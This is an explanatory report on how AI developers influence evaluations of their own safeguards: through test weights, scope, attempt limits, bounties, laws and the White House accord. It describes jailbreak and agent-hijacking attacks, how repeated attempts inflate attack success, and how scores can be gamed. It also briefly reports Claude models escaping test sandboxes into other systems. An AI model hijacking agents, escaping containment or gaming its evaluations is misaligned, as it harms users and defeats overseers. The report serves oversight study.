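# Developer self-reported confidence in AI security evaluations and its effect on honesty

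## What does it mean for a developer to declare how strong its safeguards are?

AI companies try to stop people from misusing their systems, and outsiders test whether those efforts work. The company often influences these tests before they start. It may tell the testers which kinds of attack should count most, set the conditions under which they attack, exclude some products and harms, or state how likely its defences are to hold. Each of these is a *declaration*, a statement made before testing about where the defences are strong. Declarations can give testers knowledge that only the company has, but they can also keep testers away from the places where the company expects its defences to fail.

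The *developer* is the company that built the system and its defences (security engineers usually say "defender"). The *evaluator* is the outside party that runs or commissions the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this work.

### Safeguards, red teams and hold rates

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop misuse or hijacking of an AI system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen each request and answer. The developer also bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, checks identities to make it harder for banned users to return, and pays outsiders who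 report ways around the safeguards. An attack may get past one safeguard but be stopped by another, so testing the model alone can give quite different results from testing the finished product.

In misuse, the attacker is a user who wants help with something like a weapon or a computer intrusion. They look for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the system to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In hijacking, someone else attacks the user through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in a message, file or web page that the agent will read during a legitimate task, and the agent follows them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers this second threat.

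A *red team* is a group of people or programs assigned to defeat a safeguard under agreed rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the term comes from military war games by way of cybersecurity. CSET warns that a red team can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there is none.

An *attack trial* is one standardised attempt to defeat a safeguard, and its result is recorded as "held" or "broken". The *hold rate* is the probability that the safeguard holds in one trial. Most published results instead give the attack success rate, which is one minus the hold rate, so an attack success rate of 20% means a hold rate of 0.80.

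The measured strength of a system's safeguards depends in good part on how the test is set up. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate has a definite meaning only once someone has specified what counts as a success, what mix of goals the attackers pursue, and under what conditions they work. One published comparison they re-examined had reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, while the older one had only one. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, it works at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore succeeds about 98% of the time when it gets 392 tries.

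In a hypothetical case that illustrates the incentives, a developer has safeguards in three equally important domains. It knows their true hold rates, but the evaluator does not.

| Domain | True hold rate | Expected breaks in 100 attack trials |
|---|---|---|
| Biology misuse | 0.95 | 5 |
| Cyber misuse | 0.80 | 20 |
| Agent hijacking | 0.50 | 50 |

The true average is 0.75. The figures are made up, but the unevenness is realistic. In the tests behind UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other misuse of the same model. Developers had added extra safeguards, such as dedicated monitoring models, specifically for biology.

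### Four forms of declaration

An overall score is an average, so it depends on how much weight each task gets. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on agents running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57%, but success varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked, while the file theft rarely did. CAISI weighted all five equally. A developer who chose the weights could have raised or lowered the average substantially without changing the system. In the worked example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has that control, although the example doesn't mention weights. The developer's threat experts write the set of harmful requests that the red team must get answered, and a type with twice as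 many requests has twice the influence on the result.

The developer may set the test conditions, including which version testers attack, how many attempts they get and what access they have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get all five biology-safety questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial wins.

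Each of these settings can matter a great deal. When CAISI repeated its five hijacking attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. VentureBeat reported no successful hijacks of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, the same kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. These figures are dated, since Anthropic later recorded the best result yet on an outside hijacking benchmark with Claude Mythos 5, but they show how much results can differ between settings. The instructions given to a model also matter. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation.

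The test conditions a developer sets don't always favor the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a collaboration in which the company gave UK AISI model variants without some of their guardrails, showed it the reasoning of the internal safety monitors and turned off account bans, advantages that ordinary attackers don't have. But the red team was looking for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", so the developer also decided what counted as harm.

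The **scope** of a test is the list of systems, versions, attack types and harms that it covers. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March, it put jailbreaks out of scope and said that it runs separate private campaigns on some harms, such as biological risk. It accepted hijacks of its agents only if they worked at least half the time. This threshold excludes a hijack that works 40% of the time, even though an attacker with five independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. Scope also changes with the product line. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing programme, with only GPT-5.6 in scope after the 27th of that month.

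The developer can instead **state a probability**, such as "in biology misuse, under these conditions, our safeguards will hold in 95% of attack trials." This is the clearest of the four forms because it has only one meaning. By contrast, a heavy weight on biology might express confidence in the biology safeguards or a sincere belief that biological weapons are the worst danger, and a narrow scope might hide a weakness or reflect a small budget. Trials can also check a stated probability. If the developer says 95% and the red team breaks the safeguard in 20 of 100 independent trials, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. Payment formulas called proper scoring rules can also encourage honesty, because the honest figure earns the most on average. The probability does need its conditions attached, for the reason Chouldechova and colleagues give: a safeguard that holds 95% of the time against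 one attempt is much weaker than one that holds 95% of the time against 200 attempts.

### Why ask the developer, and why hesitate

The developer has usually attacked its own system far more than anyone else has. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one chip running for about eighty years, to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. An outside red team works on a much smaller scale. An expert took more than seven hours to jailbreak the best-defended system in UK AISI's comparison, so one person would complete five or six such searches in a working week.

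When trials are that scarce, it matters how the evaluator divides them. Suppose the evaluator in the three-domain example can run only 30. Ten in each domain should produce 7.5 breaks on average. All 30 in agent hijacking should produce 15, and all 30 in biology only 1.5. If the aim is to find and fix flaws, a developer that honestly identifies its weakest domain helps the evaluator find twice as many breaks as an even split would. Something like this happened in the 2025 collaboration, in which UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says the inside access helped expose failures that would otherwise have been much harder to find. The company was promoting the partnership, but its explanation is plausible.

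A declaration also records what the developer intended its safeguards to do. Under UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first writes down what its safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. It then gathers evidence and argues that the safeguards meet the requirement, preferably with outside reviewers reading the argument. If an attack covered by the requirement later succeeds, the developer cannot easily say that it never meant to stop attacks of that kind.

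However, a developer that rates its own safeguards gains from a good result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements may draw on a great deal of inside access but are less credible than statements from people without a conflict of interest. The company judging whether a release is safe is also trying to ship it quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, and they note that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The danger is *strategic underexposure*, which means arranging the weights, conditions or scope so that known weak points get little testing or none. In the three-domain example, a developer that keeps agent hijacking out of scope can publish an average of 0.875 from perfectly accurate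 measurements.

A developer may also be sincere but wrong about how strong its safeguards are. The strongest existing attack on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time in one of CAISI's test environments. Then CAISI and UK AISI red teamers wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Anyone who had relied on the older attacks could have declared a hold rate near 0.89 in good faith. Other models were vulnerable too. In the contest behind CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts on 13 leading models and hijacked every one at least once. Even an honest declaration therefore depends on which attacks the developer has thought to try.

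### Deciding where to test and deciding how results count

How much the conflict of interest distorts a declaration depends on how the evaluator uses it. The evaluator may use the declaration to decide which domains get more trials, or may let it affect the published score. A developer could gain from overstating its safeguards under one use and from understating them under the other.

An evaluator that uses declarations to direct its testing has good reason to probe confident claims hardest, because the decision to release the system rests on them. Suppose it runs 50 trials in any domain where the developer declares a hold rate of 0.90 or more, and 10 trials elsewhere. Suppose also that the true rate in biology is 0.95. If the developer declares 0.95, the chance that the red team breaks the safeguard at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If it declares 0.80, it faces only 10 trials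 and the chance falls to about 40%. The expected hold rate in testing is 0.95 either way, so a developer that cared only about its average would have no reason to understate. But a single break can mean a bad headline, a delayed launch or an expensive repair, and a developer that cares about those will understate.

A developer can raise its expected score by overstating its safeguards if the evaluator, short of trials, publishes the midpoint between the declared hold rate and the measured one. In biology, where the true rate is 0.95, an honest declaration gives an expected score of 0.95, and a declaration of 1.00 gives 0.975. The incentive to overstate is greater where the safeguard is weak. A developer that declares 0.90 for agent hijacking, where the true rate is 0.50, can expect a published score of 0.70, which alone raises its three-domain average from 0.75 to about 0.82.

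The declaration's two roles, directing the trials and counting toward the result, create opposing incentives only if the evaluator tests where the developer declares high confidence. If the evaluator instead targets declared weaknesses, as it would to find the most flaws with its 30 trials, then declaring 0.50 confidence in agent hijacking attracts more testing there. Both roles then reward overstatement, and the developer has the most reason to overstate its weakest safeguards.

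Many arrangements serve both purposes at once. A harm that is out of scope gets no trials and adds nothing to the score. When an evaluator uses one stated probability for both purposes, however, it cannot tell from the number alone whether a declared 0.80 in biology is an honest estimate, a 0.95 lowered to avoid attention, or a 0.60 raised to earn credit.

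## Where do AI developers already set the terms of their own tests?

Several arrangements for testing AI safeguards exist in late 2026, and in all of them the developer makes some of the choices that shape the result. It may choose which harms to test for, the conditions of attack, the model version, the evaluator, or which findings become public. A company that runs a bug bounty chooses nearly everything except how the attackers attack. A company that signed the European Union's code of practice must assess four risks it did not choose, and usually must also bring in outside evaluators.

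### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most testing takes place under a policy that the company wrote for itself. This policy, called a *frontier safety framework* ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models), lists the dangerous abilities the company will look for, the level at which each becomes a serious concern, and the safeguards it will then put in place. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and AI firms. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, to assess what each framework commits its company to.

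The company chooses which harms to test for and what thresholds to meet, and it can revise both. Suppose its framework requires biology safeguards to hold in 90% of attack trials and sets no figure for agent hijacking. The developer in the three-domain example, whose true hold rates are 95% for biology and 50% for agent hijacking, could honestly report full compliance without mentioning that its hijacking safeguard fails half the time.

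Companies usually report results in a *system card*, a document published with a new model that describes how they tested it and what they found. Outside testers contribute by invitation. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, asked OpenAI about its o3 model, the company named the US and UK government institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI had given outside assessors early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as well as the final candidates for launch. Including the final candidates is good practice, since an assessor who sees only an early copy may describe a model that nobody will use. OpenAI said that it reports the assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

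Industry guidance gives developers the same latitude. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can complement either stage, and developers may bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible, because testing a half-built safeguard reveals little about the finished one. But the developer, which has a stake in the result, decides when a test would be meaningful.

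### The UK principles for misuse safeguards

UK AISI's principles, which the institute published in 2025, turn the developer's choices into a written argument. The developer works through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against which attackers.
2. Describe the safeguards that are supposed to achieve it.
3. Gather evidence that they do, for example from red teaming.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release, since attackers will find new methods.
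5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

Under UK AISI's method, the developer chooses the harm, the imagined attacker and the standard of success, while the institute supplies the order of the argument and the questions it has to answer. The method is voluntary, so the developer also decides whether anyone outside sees the finished argument.

Whether a developer meets its security target depends heavily on which attacker it chooses. Suppose a developer requires only that its biology safeguards defeat a novice who spends one day trying. An expert who breaks them in seven hours has not shown that the developer missed its target, because the target covers only novices. If the requirement is in writing, a reviewer can see that it leaves out experts and ask why. An attack success rate alone would not reveal that omission.

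### Bug bounties

In a bounty, outsiders decide how to attack and the company decides almost everything else, as OpenAI did in its biology and safety bounties. Letting outsiders choose their attacks still has some value, because they may try methods that the company's staff would not have thought of, and they get paid for succeeding.

The public may learn little from the results of these tests. When OpenAI invited applications for its GPT-5 biology bounty in 2025, it chose the participants and put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy has a safety rationale, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons questions is dangerous. But an outsider who hears nothing from a bounty cannot tell whether the safeguards held or someone broke them and the company quietly fixed the flaw.

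### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI has written more than most companies about how outsiders should test it. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, with recommendations for designing tests of safeguards and capabilities that it hoped would inform emerging standards. It had earlier described the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, and said their work gives it "additional protections against self-confirmation". OpenAI has experience with such tests that a newcomer lacks, but it is also the company under test, so its advice on what makes a test valid affects its own results.

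A fuller statement followed on 22 September, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes its four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work, which rest on two definitions. A *safety claim* is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it must specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and where it stops holding. A *safety case* combines such claims into one argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must also include the remaining uncertainty and risk. A stated hold rate for biology misuse, with its conditions, would be a safety claim.

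OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, from training through to public release. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether the company's staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception or *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. This goes well beyond running a fixed list of attacks, because assessors who can question the argument can also question what it leaves out. OpenAI expects to divide the work among several assessors according to their expertise. That makes sense for a technical subject, but a weakness that falls between two assessors' areas may get no attention unless someone is responsible for reviewing the whole.

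Another of the four areas is the safeguards around the model. Assessors would have what OpenAI calls grey box access, which is more than an ordinary user has but less than full access to the model's inner workings. They would test whether the safeguards survive jailbreaks and stop the model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of its agents under realistic conditions, including how the agents interact with access controls and *sandboxes*, the closed environments meant to contain them.

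Constantin reports that a lab would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and that it could ask for redactions. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay makes it harder for readers to learn how strong the safeguards were at launch. If an assessor breaks agent hijacking safeguards in half of all trials and the lab repairs them before the report comes out, the headline may well be about the repair. A redaction request is harder to judge from outside, because a reader can't see whether removing the missing lines protected the public or the company.

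OpenAI put some of this into practice on 16 November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from within. An *embedded assessor* is an outsider who works at the company for a time, in this case in a secure on-site environment. The protocols cover how the parties set and revise the scope and settle disputes, and how assessors talk with employees. They also address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cooling-off periods, and publication through periods of *responsible disclosure*, in which a company learns of a problem before the public does.

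OpenAI selected the four outside organisations in its pilot and agrees the scope of the work with them. An embedded assessor can see things that no outside attacker can, such as whether a monitoring system was switched on. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant outsiders "employee level" access, and that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of the promise. On the day of the announcement, Altman said that outside opinions on the company's safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". The programme gives the four groups a place inside the company that they did not have before, but OpenAI could narrow or end it because no law requires it.

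### California's SB 53

California made part of this compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

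In SB 53, the legislature defined a catastrophic risk broadly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Ordinary agent hijacking, such as the theft of one user's files, would rarely qualify. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about the weakest domain in the three-domain example.

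Developers choose almost everything else, including their thresholds and tests. Their frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the law does not require them to hire any. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they describe and justify what they cut and keep the full version for five years.

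The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lie in a framework can therefore be penalised where the same lie in a blog post may not be. However, the safest declaration in law may be a vague one, which is the least useful to an evaluator. A court could recognise that a company had broken a promise of a hold rate of at least 0.90, but a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" has much less to fear.

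*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviews how California should put the law into effect. It describes the law as an exchange in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and in return government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. This arrangement is meant to produce evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. On this view, the law deliberately lets developers set their own terms, at least for now.

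The bargain depends on verification, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They also treat basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be, as open choices. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. Few people are able to do the verification. One member of the review's writing group has since moved to Anthropic and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI, while another writer works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The review lists these moves openly and they don't discredit it, but they suggest how often the same people take on different roles in developing, assessing and reviewing AI.

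### The European code of practice

The EU's rules give developers less discretion. The AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. A July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies may sign the code or prove their compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

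Signatories to the code must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others. Developers still define the levels of each risk and decide which level is acceptable, so they set much of the standard by which their models are judged. They then report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office before putting it on the market.

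The code also requires a signatory to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to its own staff. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, and when the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Evaluators count as independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and the company does not control their conclusions. The code also bars the company from storing or analysing the evaluators' test inputs without permission. This rule matters for honesty in testing because a developer that can watch the attacks in progress can patch its safeguards against those particular attacks.

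Even so, the company appoints the evaluator, and the public sees less than the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight that lets developers submit advanced models for government testing before release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because of concerns about a similar policy. Testing under the order is voluntary, so the developer decides whether a given model gets tested at all.

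The administration has been warier of compulsion, especially by the states. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from a costly patchwork of state laws. SB 53 is a state law of that general kind.

Questions have also arisen about the government's own evaluator, CAISI. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the administration's new term for AI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A government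 evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its fee, but it may face pressure from others.

### The White House accord

The most prominent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

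Each company undertakes to do four things, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost clause by clause:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
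- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended
- have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with what they find

Three of the signatories that agreed to the clause on hacking had recently disclosed such incidents themselves. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

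The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, which may have set itself a low standard. Suppose the developer in the three-domain example designs its hijacking safeguard to hold in at least 40% of attacks. If the auditor measures 50%, it can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. The accord sets no minimum hold rate, list of attacks or model version for the test. Its four commitments also don't provide for publishing what the auditor finds. The reports go to the board committee, although the signatories say the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence.

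The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. SpaceX now appears on the list of companies in place of xAI, which it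 had taken over.

That gave any company without an auditor four weeks to find one, and it set the hiring deadline a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired in December may not yet know which standards the controls are supposed to meet, and the company will be writing them as the audit begins. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring safety could be a broader job than checking controls against a company's intentions, but the phrase may describe only the internal team's work.

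### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Desai (2026), who works in auditing, objects in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Another might agree a narrow scope with its evaluator, get a favourable report, and let customers mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system.

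Avani Desai runs Schellman, which, as the article discloses, provides accredited AI assurance services. Rules that required accreditation would bring it business. Another auditor has a similar interest, and that auditor's Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues for rules partly because they would protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the remedy, but they don't affect the complaint, which anyone can check against a text that calls only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

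Neither the signatories nor the administration appears to have answered Desai directly. The nearest thing to a reply came earlier, at the signing, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and something "the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The vice president spoke more generally, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

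The December deadlines require hiring before the definitions are worked out, so each company will decide for itself who is qualified and independent, at least in the first round. It is reasonable to start with a short text that six competitors will sign and define the terms later, and some companies may decide well. OpenAI's embedded programme already has rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI wrote itself.

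Several proposals would take that decision away from the developer, or at least narrow it. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. Reports would state what the assessor examined and what it left out. Desai also warns that the process must stay affordable for smaller developers, and points to a new service that pairs SOC 2, an established security examination, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Constantin reports that Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases. Such a framework could require every developer to state its claims in a form that others can test, though the developer would still write the first draft.

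### Who chooses what

| Arrangement | What the developer chooses | What others fix |
|---|---|---|
| Own framework and system card | Harms, thresholds, tests, model version, evaluators, most of what it publishes | Nothing, unless a law such as SB 53 applies |
| UK AISI safeguard principles | Whether to use them, the harm, the attacker, the standard of success, the evidence | The five steps of the argument |
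| Bug bounty | Harms, product, version, definition of a win, prizes, often the participants and secrecy | The attackers' methods |
| OpenAI's outside and embedded assessors | The assessors, the priorities and the protocols; it may request redactions | The assessors' conclusions; scope is partly open to negotiation |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds, tests, whether to use outside evaluators, redactions it can justify | The definition of catastrophic risk, publication of a framework and summaries, penalties |
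| EU code, safety and security chapter | Whether to sign, acceptable risk levels, which qualified evaluator to appoint | Four risks, a report to the AI Office, outside evaluation with exceptions, a definition of independence |
| June 2026 executive order | Whether to submit a model | A government body does the testing |
| White House accord | The auditor, the internal standards, the scope of the audit, whether to publish | Four broad commitments and the dates agreed in December, none of them legally binding |

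## How much can a developer gain by choosing the weights or the test conditions?

A developer that chooses the weights in the three-domain example can raise its score from 0.75 to 0.95 without improving any safeguard. Choosing the test conditions can move the score further, and the change is harder for a reader to undo.

### Choosing the weights

If the score is a weighted average of the hold rates, it equals 0.95*w*₁ + 0.80*w*₂ + 0.50*w*₃, where the weights on biology, cyber and agent hijacking sum to one. Equal weights give a score of 0.75. Every 0.01 of weight that the developer moves from hijacking to biology adds 0.0045 to the score, and every 0.01 from cyber to biology adds 0.0015. These gains stay constant, so the developer moves all the weight to biology, which raises the score to 0.95.

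The evaluator learns from this only which domain the developer thinks is strongest. A developer with hold rates of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.05 would submit the same weights.

An evaluator might therefore require a weight of at least 0.2 on each domain. The developer's best choice is then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for a score of 0.57 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.83. With a floor of *f* on each weight, the developer can gain (1 − 3*f*) × 0.20 over the true average. The gain disappears only at *f* = 1/3, when the developer has no choice of weights. The floor limits the inflation but gives the evaluator no new information, since the developer still puts as much weight as it can on its best domain.

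A different payment rule gets more information out of the weights. Suppose the evaluator runs one attack trial in each domain. It pays the developer *c* + log(*w*) for each domain that holds, where *w* is the weight on that domain, *c* is a constant and the logarithm is the natural one. It pays nothing for a domain that breaks. The developer's expected payment is

0.95(*c* + log *w*₁) + 0.80(*c* + log *w*₂) + 0.50(*c* + log *w*₃).

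The logarithm falls steeply as a weight approaches zero, so neglecting a domain sharply reduces the expected payment. Adding a little weight to a domain with hold rate *h* and weight *w* raises the expected payment at the rate *h*/*w*. If this rate were higher in one domain than in another, the developer could gain by moving weight to the first. The rates are therefore equal at the best weights, so the weights are proportional to the hold rates. The three hold rates sum to 2.25, so the best weights are 0.95/2.25, 0.80/2.25 and 0.50/2.25, or about 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22.

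The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so with *c* = 0 the developer would lose money whenever a safeguard held, and would do best to let all of them fail. Even *c* = 2 is too low here, because the developer would earn about 2.10 on average with honest weights but could earn about 2.29 by switching off its hijacking safeguard and dividing the weight between the other two domains. Setting *c* = 3 and requiring every weight to be at least 0.05 removes this incentive, because log(0.05) is just above −3 and the developer then always earns something when a safeguard holds.

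With those settings, honest weights earn 4.35 on average, while putting 0.90 on biology and 0.05 on each of the others earns 2.76. Equal weights earn 4.28, less than 2% below honest weights. Because small distortions reduce earnings far less than extreme ones, a developer with another reason to distort its weights slightly, such as publicity, would lose very little by doing so.

The evaluator can also learn only the ratios between hold rates from the weights. A developer with rates of 0.475, 0.40 and 0.25, exactly half those in the example, would choose the same weights of 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22, although its safeguards break far more often. If the evaluator measures the hold rate in one domain, it can estimate the others, but only as accurately as the developer knows its own safeguards. For example, if trials put biology at 0.95, the weights imply 0.95 × 0.22/0.42, or about 0.50, for agent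 hijacking.

### Choosing the number of attempts

Choosing the weights can't raise a developer's weighted average above the hold rate in its best domain. Choosing the test conditions can, because they change the hold rates themselves.

Over ten independent attempts, a hold rate of 0.80 falls to 0.80^10, or about 0.11, and one of 0.95 falls to about 0.60. A developer that limits testers to a single attempt can still truthfully report 0.80 and 0.95.

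A developer can also inflate its result by repeating the whole test and publishing only the best score. Suppose it runs ten separate tests of 100 trials each on a safeguard whose true hold rate is 0.80. The measured rate varies between tests with a standard deviation of √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.04. The highest of the ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 0.86. Critics of AI leaderboards often complain about this kind of selective reporting.

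| Domain | One attempt | Survives ten independent attempts | Best of ten 100-trial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology misuse | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Cyber misuse | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Agent hijacking | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Developers gain less from reporting the best of several tests when each test is larger. With 1,000 trials per test, picking the best of ten would raise a score of 0.80 only to about 0.82. More trials don't shrink the gap between the figures for one attempt and ten, because that gap comes from measuring different things about the same safeguard, not from noise.

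The ten-attempt column is calculated as if every attempt had the same chance of success, which isn't true of real attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong hijacking attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because some attacks keep failing however often they are repeated.

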